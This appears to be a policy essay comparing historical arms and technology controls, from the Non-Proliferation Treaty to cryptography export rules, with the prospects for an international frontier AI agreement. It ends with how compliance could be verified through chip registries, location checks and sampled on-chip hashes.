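Inspectors found evidence that North Korea was breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty did not stop it from building a bomb. North Korea joined in 1985 and first let inspectors check its declaration in 1992. Their analysis of its plutonium suggested that it had separated more than it admitted. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. North Korea finally left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments knew for more than a decade that it was in breach, but none was willing to risk a war on the Korean peninsula to stop it.

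Many states that complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty had little wish to break it. Sweden had effectively ended its weapons research before the treaty was ready. West Germany had American protection, and South Korea and Taiwan abandoned secret programs in the 1970s and 1980s under heavy American pressure. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining in 1991. One could conclude that American alliances and threats limited the spread of nuclear weapons and that the treaty only formalized the result.

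States with little interest in the bomb were readier to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes its effect hard to measure. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu adjusted for this statistically and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Statistical adjustment cannot recover what governments privately intended in 1968, so this is moderate evidence rather than proof. But it is consistent with what happened in individual cases. The treaty gave Washington a legal ground for its pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, and inspection gave neighbours some reason not to start programmes out of fear. Without the treaty there would probably be more than nine nuclear powers today, though far fewer than 25.

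### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The non-nuclear states have largely kept their side of the bargain, and many of them think the nuclear states have not. In May 2026 diplomats from 130 countries spent four weeks in New York reviewing the NPT and could not agree on a final document, for the third conference in a row. The main quarrel, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), was between the United States and Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection.

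In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each broke down over one regional dispute, and argues that such conferences should not focus on such disputes. The parties did all affirm the treaty itself. Still, a government deciding whether to admit inspectors will have noticed that inspected sites in Iran were bombed.

The United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, signed New START in 2010. The treaty limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in decades no treaty limits the two countries' nuclear forces.

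Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant recalled that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

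Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. They announced no talks on cutting weapons. China has always refused to join such talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration.

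Woolf's history of the earlier treaties helps to explain how they could disappear so easily. The agreements of the 1970s limited launchers but not deployed warheads. The deep cuts came in the 1980s and after the Cold War, when relations had improved and both governments had decided they could manage with fewer weapons. The treaties then recorded the lower numbers, so on this account they followed a change of mind more than they caused one. They did give each side regular, reliable knowledge of the other's forces, which satellites can only partly replace. Neither side now has inspectors at the other's bases, so each will have to rely more on suspicion in its planning.

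### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed in 1972. The army had shown that the weapons could work, but they were slow and hard to aim, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. His advisers also worried that germs might become a cheap weapon of mass destruction for small countries. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, remembered asking what would happen if somebody used germs against America, and Nixon answering that he would use nuclear weapons. The United States had begun destroying its stocks by the time it signed the convention.

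The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons outright. Its parties may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether an activity is allowed depends on its purpose, since a laboratory needs live anthrax to make an anthrax vaccine. The convention had no inspectorate. A party that suspected another of breaking the ban could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

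The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian organisation making drugs and vaccines. Its institutes, alongside older military laboratories, secretly worked on plague, smallpox, anthrax and Marburg virus and tried to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, said it had about 30,000 staff. Its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was designed to produce hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

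In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, but for years outside scientists could not decide who was right, and some eminent ones found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Matthew Meselson, Jeanne Guillemin and their colleagues interviewed families and mapped where each victim had been during the day. Their 1994 paper in *Science* showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip running from the laboratory in the direction the wind blew on 2 April. Sheep and cows had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Before the paper was published, President Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

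People, rather than formal procedures, exposed the programme as a whole. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up and were evasive, but a laboratory worker told them about research on smallpox, which the managers then tried to deny. Since the visitors learned this much from unwilling hosts in two weeks, regular inspections would at least have made the work harder. They might still have missed it, because a factory that makes vaccines can use the same tanks for weapons and clean them before inspectors arrive.

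Soviet leaders may have cheated partly because they thought the Americans were cheating too. Alibek wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that his colleagues never believed Nixon, and that he himself became convinced only in December 1991, when he toured the abandoned American sites. He left for the United States the next year. If he is right, inspections in America might have helped reassure Moscow. But fear doesn't explain everything. Leading biologists had promoted the new programme partly because it brought money and modern equipment to a science that Soviet politics had ruined under Stalin, and once Biopreparat existed, thousands of careers depended on it.

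The Biological Weapons Convention restrained neither superpower when it mattered most, because the United States had already ended its offensive programme and the Soviet Union continued its own. The convention may even have helped the Soviet military by making the West less watchful. At best, it made these weapons shameful. No government now admits to having them, and when Yeltsin ended the offensive programme by decree in 1992, he had an existing legal commitment to return to.

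Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of drug companies and American defensive research. Both objections had some truth to them.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The diplomats who wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had seen what happened to a ban without inspection, and Iraq had recently used gas on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers. They produced the most intrusive arms treaty ever to cover private industry. It gives an organisation in The Hague, the OPCW, four ways to check:

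- Each state declares its chemical weapons and the plants that made them.
- Inspectors watch the destruction of the weapons.
- They make routine visits to civilian factories that handle chemicals on the treaty's lists, from nerve agents down to ordinary industrial ingredients.
- Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands.

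Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are weaker than they sound. The host country may wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive before letting them into the site, and may cover equipment or papers unrelated to chemical weapons. The US Congress went further in 1998 by passing a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 28 years. Each knew that it might be inspected next, and that a search that found nothing would embarrass whoever had requested it.

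The main American chemical trade association helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied for its ratification. The treaty forbids members to trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so American firms stood to lose customers if the Senate refused to ratify it.

Eight states declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, nearly all of it Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both several years after the final deadline of 2012. The convention was only one reason for the destruction. Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing stock in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and make deep cuts. Leaking shells had also become a nuisance to both countries. India's case is stronger evidence of the convention's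 effect. In 1992 India declared jointly with Pakistan that it had no chemical weapons. When it joined the convention five years later, it admitted to about 1,000 tonnes, and by 2009 it had destroyed them under inspection. Without the convention, it would have had no obvious reason to disclose them.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of attack. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburban area of Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb Syria, and within weeks American and Russian diplomats agreed on a plan for Syria to surrender its chemical weapons. Inspectors removed about 1,300 tonnes during a civil war, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) won the Nobel Peace Prize.

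But Syria had not declared everything. Its air force used sarin again in April 2017, at Khan Shaykhun, and dropped chlorine on several towns. Chlorine is especially hard to control because every country needs it to purify water, so no treaty could ban it. Investigators for the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia then used its veto in the Security Council to end their joint inquiry, and the strongest penalty the convention's members imposed was the suspension of Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. They had more than 100 suspected sites to examine, compared with the 26 that Syria had declared.

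Russia's record is harder to excuse. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, someone smeared a nerve agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after spraying herself from a perfume bottle the attackers had thrown away. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret and that was not on the treaty's lists. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation. The opposition leader Alexei Navalny nearly died of a similar poison in 2020. Russia denies involvement in both cases.

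The Chemical Weapons Convention has probably made a difference to chemical warfare by armies. An army that wants to fight with gas needs hundreds of tonnes of it, along with filled shells and trained troops. Syria gave up most of a substantial arsenal that it had wanted to keep, though only under the threat of American bombing. Factory inspections will not find the few grams of poison that an assassin needs.

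## Controls on civilian technology, and what made controls hold

Frontier AI is mostly a commercial product, whereas nerve agents have little use outside war and assassination. Past attempts to restrain civilian technologies may therefore be a better guide than chemical weapons controls to how companies and governments would behave.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were close to ideal for refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam because they are cheap and stable and don't burn. But in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that this stability would let CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation. In IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, one of the two recalls that they took the finding to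 officials and journalists as well as scientists because they saw no other way to get anything done.

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before anyone had established that CFCs caused the loss, and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by about 1998. After scientists established the link, governments agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

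Giving up CFCs was a smaller sacrifice than it looked. A few companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, when it had reason to think it could sell the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion, and that the benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country acted. By that estimate, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

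Many other countries had weaker reasons to join, so negotiators added incentives. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so staying out became more inconvenient as more countries joined. The International Science Council credits these trade limits with discouraging free riders. Poorer countries also got later deadlines and a fund, paid for by rich countries, that covered their costs. According to the Multilateral Fund (2005), only 21 developing countries had ratified the protocol when the fund's secretariat opened in January 1991. China joined that June and India a year later, after both had held out for money.

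Some substitutes for ozone-depleting substances also harm ozone and had later deadlines, so the International Science Council is too generous in saying that all 142 developing countries had completely phased out ozone-depleting substances by 2010. UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) puts the reduction by 2011 at over 87 per cent in developing countries and about 98 per cent worldwide. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that the World Meteorological Organization now puts the figure at 99 per cent and expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around the middle of the century. Weather made ozone loss worse in 2026, but the long-term recovery is still on track, according to the American weather agency NOAA (2026).

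Scientists discovered the most serious known breach of the Montreal Protocol because they kept sampling the air. Production of CFC-11, used in foam, should have ended everywhere by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that its concentration was falling more slowly than before, and calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. EFCTC, which represents European fluorocarbon makers, replied that the extra emissions would not significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery even if they continued at the same level.

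*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year to eastern China. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that this was only 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest may have come from places the monitoring stations did not cover, such as Africa, South America and other parts of Asia.

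The Chinese government and industry then acted, and emissions fell. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* estimates that eastern China had up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 that could still leak out in 2019 than before 2013, but that the ozone layer's recovery had not been substantially delayed. Matthew Rigby told Morton (2019) in *Banned CFC emissions tracked to eastern China* that without the air records, "we would have no idea that new production was occurring". Those records may not continue, since the WMO warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

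### The recombinant DNA pause and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to another's. Some of them feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere, in a letter published in *Science*, to put off the most dangerous experiments. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

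The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more containment it needed, up to sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The rules became official guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. Berg's committee had also asked for the conference and a permanent advisory committee, and *Asilomar Conference* notes that it got both.

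The feared accidents did not happen. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special permission. Commercial pressure existed from the start. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one experiment, in which John Morrow and others put frog genes into bacteria, alarmed biologists and attracted entrepreneurs. Relaxing the rules was still reasonable, because the scientists had learned that the work was safer than they had feared. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and this case fits that advice better than almost any treaty does.

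Restraint was also easy to maintain. Only a limited number of laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and nobody had to give up more than a few months' work. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), counts the pause as a success. It notes that five Soviet scientists came to Asilomar and joined the consensus, and quotes Donald Fredrickson, later head of the NIH, as saying that a politically divided world could still hold "an undivided scientific community". But the Soviet government had founded Biopreparat two years before the meeting and wanted the new genetics for its weapons. The scientists did agree, but Washington could learn almost nothing from their agreement about what the Soviet state was doing.

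### Editing the human germline

Germline editing alters an embryo in a way that passes to that person's descendants, whereas most gene therapy changes only the patient. It became practical with CRISPR, a precise editing tool that researchers had developed by 2013. By 2015, scientists were calling for a moratorium on its use in human reproduction. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited such use and that none expressly permitted it without restriction.

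In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had broken Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. BioNews' *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes* describes the condemnation as universal. But Vermeer calls the case a failure of governance, partly because other researchers had known about the experiment and had not stopped it.

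The scandal led to no treaty. When a group of scientists called for a worldwide moratorium in 2019, other leading scientists said it would not help. The American national academies and the World Health Organization both declined to recommend one outright and set out conditions for any future trials. In 2021, China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

Companies have since tested the norm. Undark (2026) describes a growing commercial push and names three start-ups that want to edit embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. The first two have closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Preventive appeared in October 2025 with $30 million, and its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The next month, three scientific and industry bodies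 repeated their call for a ten-year moratorium (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) also calls for a delay of at least ten years, because editing has not been proven safe, raises unresolved ethical questions and meets little medical need. The lack of need may explain more of the restraint than the norm does. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. The strength of the norm will remain unknown until many more people want editing, as they would if it could reliably raise intelligence.

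### Export controls on cryptography

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a government technology, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to keep strong encryption away from the foreigners it spied on. The United States classed encryption products as munitions, and by the early 1990s companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than about 40 bits.

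A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, roughly a trillion. In 1995 a French student found one by trial and error in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers. Every extra bit doubles the work, so finding a 128-bit key, the kind used in Netscape's American browser, would have taken 2⁸⁸ (about 300 million billion billion) times as long.

Foreigners could get strong encryption anyway. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters later printed the source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

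Copying alone didn't end the controls. Vermeer thinks they very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, although the determined users who worried the NSA most could obtain it. The controls became untenable when banks, shops and hospitals needed encryption on the internet and American software firms were losing sales to foreign rivals. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) advised that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the drawbacks.

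The government then relaxed its controls in stages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it loosened the rules for 56-bit products in 1998, then planned to let most foreign customers have keys of any length after a technical review. That plan became the basis of new rules in January 2000, which industry regarded as a victory, according to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that fear for the growth of the American technology industry also decided the fate of key escrow, a related policy under which the state would have kept the means to decrypt citizens' messages.

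The controls left some damage behind. Programmers had built the weak "export-grade" keys into common internet standards, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick modern software into using those keys.

### Six conditions compared

The table rates these controls and the weapons agreements on six conditions that might help a control to hold. "Low value" means that people gave up something of little commercial or military value to them. The ratings are judgements, and another reader could fairly disagree with several.

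| Case | Few capable actors | Physical bottleneck | Visible violations | Available substitutes | Low value | Shock that moved opinion | Did the control hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Never agreed |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, among members |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
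| Biological weapons, 1972 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Not in the Soviet Union |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Ozone, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for seven months |
| Germline editing | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Cryptography exports | No | No | No | No | No | No | Only as a delay |
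| Frontier AI, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | |

Whether outsiders could see violations is a better guide to which controls held than the number of capable actors or the presence of a physical bottleneck. Outsiders could see at least some violations of every control that held, but very little in the three cases that failed. The Baruch Plan failed despite having few capable actors, a physical bottleneck in uranium and the shock of Hiroshima behind it. The norm against germline editing has mostly held, even though many actors are capable of it and there is no bottleneck.

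The value of a technology and the availability of substitutes matter nearly as much. The United States could easily renounce germ weapons because it had nuclear ones, and both superpowers could easily give up atmospheric nuclear tests because they could test underground. American software companies had no substitute for strong encryption. The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception, because it failed even though a substitute existed. The Soviet military wanted germ weapons in addition to nuclear ones, and outsiders could not see into its laboratories.

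War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* uses work by Vaynman and Volpe to explain why some violations are hard to detect. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can find them. A fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon, and the factory around it holds many trade secrets. Inspectors therefore have to look more closely at a fermenter than at a silo, and the factory's owner has more to lose from letting them in.

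### Where frontier AI stands

Frontier AI appears most similar to the atomic technology that the Baruch Plan sought to control, because it has few leading developers, a physical bottleneck and enormous value to whoever owns it.

The small number of leading AI developers is an advantage because they could all meet in one room, as the CFC makers could. This advantage may not last, because cheaper chips and better methods help others catch up.

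The bottleneck in chips offers a stronger means of control than the NSA ever had over encryption, and Vermeer finds that effective controls have mostly targeted physical assets. But once a model is trained, anyone who copies its weights can run it on far less hardware than its developer needed to train it. Published weights are therefore in much the same position as PGP in 1991, and even unpublished ones may leak. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Toby Ord's argument that key ideas in AI would escape even under security like that at Los Alamos, where Soviet spies infiltrated the bomb project.

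Data centres are easy to see, but it is hard to tell from outside what they are being used for. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* observes that the building of a nuclear power plant can be detected fairly early, while a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. Anyone who broke the ban on CFC-11 left traces in the air that other countries could sample, and AI training leaves no equivalent. Detection might improve, though, since compliance checks for AI are largely untried.

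Less capable AI could substitute for advanced AI in many uses. A hospital doesn't need a superintelligence to read X-rays, and many customers would hardly notice if the best model stayed the same for two years. However, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell general ability, and the skills that make a model good at repairing software also help it attack software. *AI and Arms Control* considers a ban on all military uses of AI infeasible but argues that states could restrict particular ones, as they did when they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers. That kind of rule limits what armies do with AI but would not stop a company from building a model that it can't control.

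Of the conditions that helped controls hold, low economic value is the one AI meets least. In 2023, when the industry was much smaller, Microsoft had already invested 10 billion dollars in OpenAI, and AI Impacts expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, makes the best argument on the other side in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argues that a machine which would destroy its owner is worth nothing to the owner, so economic forces give nobody a reason to build it. She is right if the builder believes in the danger, but a builder who thinks the chance of disaster is 5 per cent will still consider the machine very valuable, though flawed.

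The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shocked people in the industry but did little harm. A worse incident would change opinion more, but not necessarily in a useful way. AI Impacts notes that Chernobyl was a good reason to design reactors responsibly, but that much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

Controls on AI can also tolerate fewer violations than controls on most of these technologies. Somebody released illicit CFC-11 for about five years before scientists noticed, and the ozone layer will still recover roughly on schedule. The norm against editing the human germline survived He Jiankui's violation of it. AI Impacts argues that two nuclear plants produce about twice the waste of one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. A control as effective as the Montreal Protocol might therefore not be enough for AI.

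Vermeer would match the form of governance to the kind of AI. Systems that are dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on traceable equipment could suit an international structure like the one for nuclear technology. Dangerous systems that many people can build would need something closer to the rules for genetic engineering. Frontier training fits the first category today, but a frontier model moves into the second once its weights are public. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that use the comparison, replies that even the differences between the two technologies can be instructive, because they can show which policies would fail for AI. One of those works, by Benjamin Boudreaux and others,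 concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could raise the same objection to any limit that froze the current American lead.

### Technologies that nobody built

Nine cases are too few to prove a pattern. Six conditions with three possible ratings each give 729 combinations, so nearly any theory about what makes controls hold will fit something in the table. Hindsight also affects the ratings. Substitutes for CFCs look readily available now, but in the early 1980s manufacturers said they would be slow and costly to develop, and companies developed them partly because of the prospect of regulation.

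People remember the weapons that exist, so they underestimate how often restraint has worked. Most comparisons with AI also start from agreements that governments actually made and leave out technologies that people quietly dropped. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), for example, draws lessons for AI from agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects dozens of abandoned technologies, including nuclear-powered aircraft and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas reports that states considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

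Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than most people think. Progress can be slow even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

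The evidence behind such lists is uneven. By late 2023, AI Impacts had investigated only three of the cases in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: nuclear power, trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines, and geoengineering (altering the climate on purpose, for example by spraying particles that reflect sunlight). It describes the others, including CFCs and human genetic engineering, as merely plausible. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year and the cost at a thousandth of that. But it notes that the benefit would be spread over the whole world, so it is unclear whether anyone was really tempted. It considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt its conclusions.

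Some of Maas's examples have simpler explanations too. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but the batteries of the time were heavy and soon ran down. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, commented on Grace's essay that the measures she calls "slowing down AI" are very different, and that some hardly seem to be about slowing it down. Those differences matter when drawing lessons from her list, because moving researchers into safety work requires far less of a company than limiting its compute.

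Maas warns against optimism about AI. Inventors have most easily given up projects that needed many years of work, had an uncertain outcome and earned nothing along the way, especially if a single institution owned the whole project or the public disliked it. But AI companies can sell each model while they develop the next.

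## Whether compliance with an AI agreement can be checked

Each new model earns money, so a government that has promised to restrain its AI companies will always be tempted to let them keep developing new ones. A rival government will want proof that the promise has been kept, and inspectors would have to get that proof from chips, buildings, records and people.

Inspectors would need to know where the large stocks of AI chips are, what those chips are running, and whether their owners have declared all of that work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks this into four claims to check: owners describe their work truthfully, the declared work follows the rules, known data centres do no other large jobs, and there are no hidden data centres. If all four are true, nobody has committed a large violation. But a government could choose to cheat where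 the checks are weakest. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time and a hidden data centre 40 per cent of the time, a government willing to build in secret would be caught only 40 per cent of the time.

Baker and colleagues consider only work that takes thousands of chips several months, because checking smaller jobs would mean intruding on small firms and even home computers. They also warn that inspectors can check only what a rule specifies. Even perfect verification that developers stayed under a limit on training compute would not show that their models are safe.

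### The risk of showing too much

Inspections that prove a state is complying with an arms agreement may also help its rival. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), consider this the main reason states so seldom limit their arms. A state must show its rival enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the rival learns how to attack or overtake it. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and the states keep arming even though both would prefer an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

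The trade-off is especially harsh for AI because an inspector who sees a model's weights might copy them, whereas counting missiles doesn't let an inspector steal one. Inspectors might also learn a technique that halves the cost of training, which may take only a few lines to write down. Even a list of data centres could help an attacker choose targets, though Baker and colleagues worry less about this risk because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

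Privacy-preserving methods are meant to let an inspector check compliance without seeing the owner's secrets. A machine that both sides trust examines the model or the code and reports only whether the owner has complied. Most technical work on AI verification is about how to build such a machine and why anyone should trust it.

### Finding the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme that much of the later work builds on. Governments would track every AI chip from the factory to its owner. The chips would store traces of what they ran, and companies would keep records to explain those traces.

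AI chips can be traced because so few factories make them. A registry would list each chip's serial number and owner, and inspectors would ask to see chips picked at random, which would expose an owner who had secretly resold some. The registry would not cover chips sold before it began. In 2023 Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of these, many of them without the necessary security features and perhaps impossible to locate, and companies have sold millions more since. China also makes some of its own chips, so a registry would need access to Chinese factories as well as to TSMC's. No international registry exists, though IFP wants the US export-control agency to track sales of American chips.

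Chips can also help show where they are. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip has not been moved to another continent, but not which building it is in. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025, so this method is closer to ready than most, at least for new chips whose owners cooperate.

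Governments can already use satellites to look for large AI data centers without anyone's permission. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so a site with 100,000 of them uses about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. The substations and cooling equipment for such a site are hard to hide. But satellite images don't show what the chips are doing, and many other industries use as much electricity, so Baker and colleagues treat the images as a supplement to stronger methods.

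### Finding out what the chips are running

In Shavit's scheme, a chip's built-in software at random moments copies the part of the AI model in the chip's memory and computes a short code, called a hash, from the copy. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but in practice only the original copy will produce it, so the owner can't later substitute something innocent. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask the owner to account for them.

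Inspectors can detect an illegal training run by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and a company with 100,000 H100s carries out one twice that size. The first half of the run is legal, so only traces from the second half count as evidence. That half occupies about 3.9 per cent of the chips for 30 days. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the chips involved will hold at least one, so a chip picked at random has a 3.7 per cent chance of holding evidence of the violation. Inspecting 62 chips that month gives a 90 per cent chance of catching it. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could find runs of roughly this size anywhere in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, compared with the roughly 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

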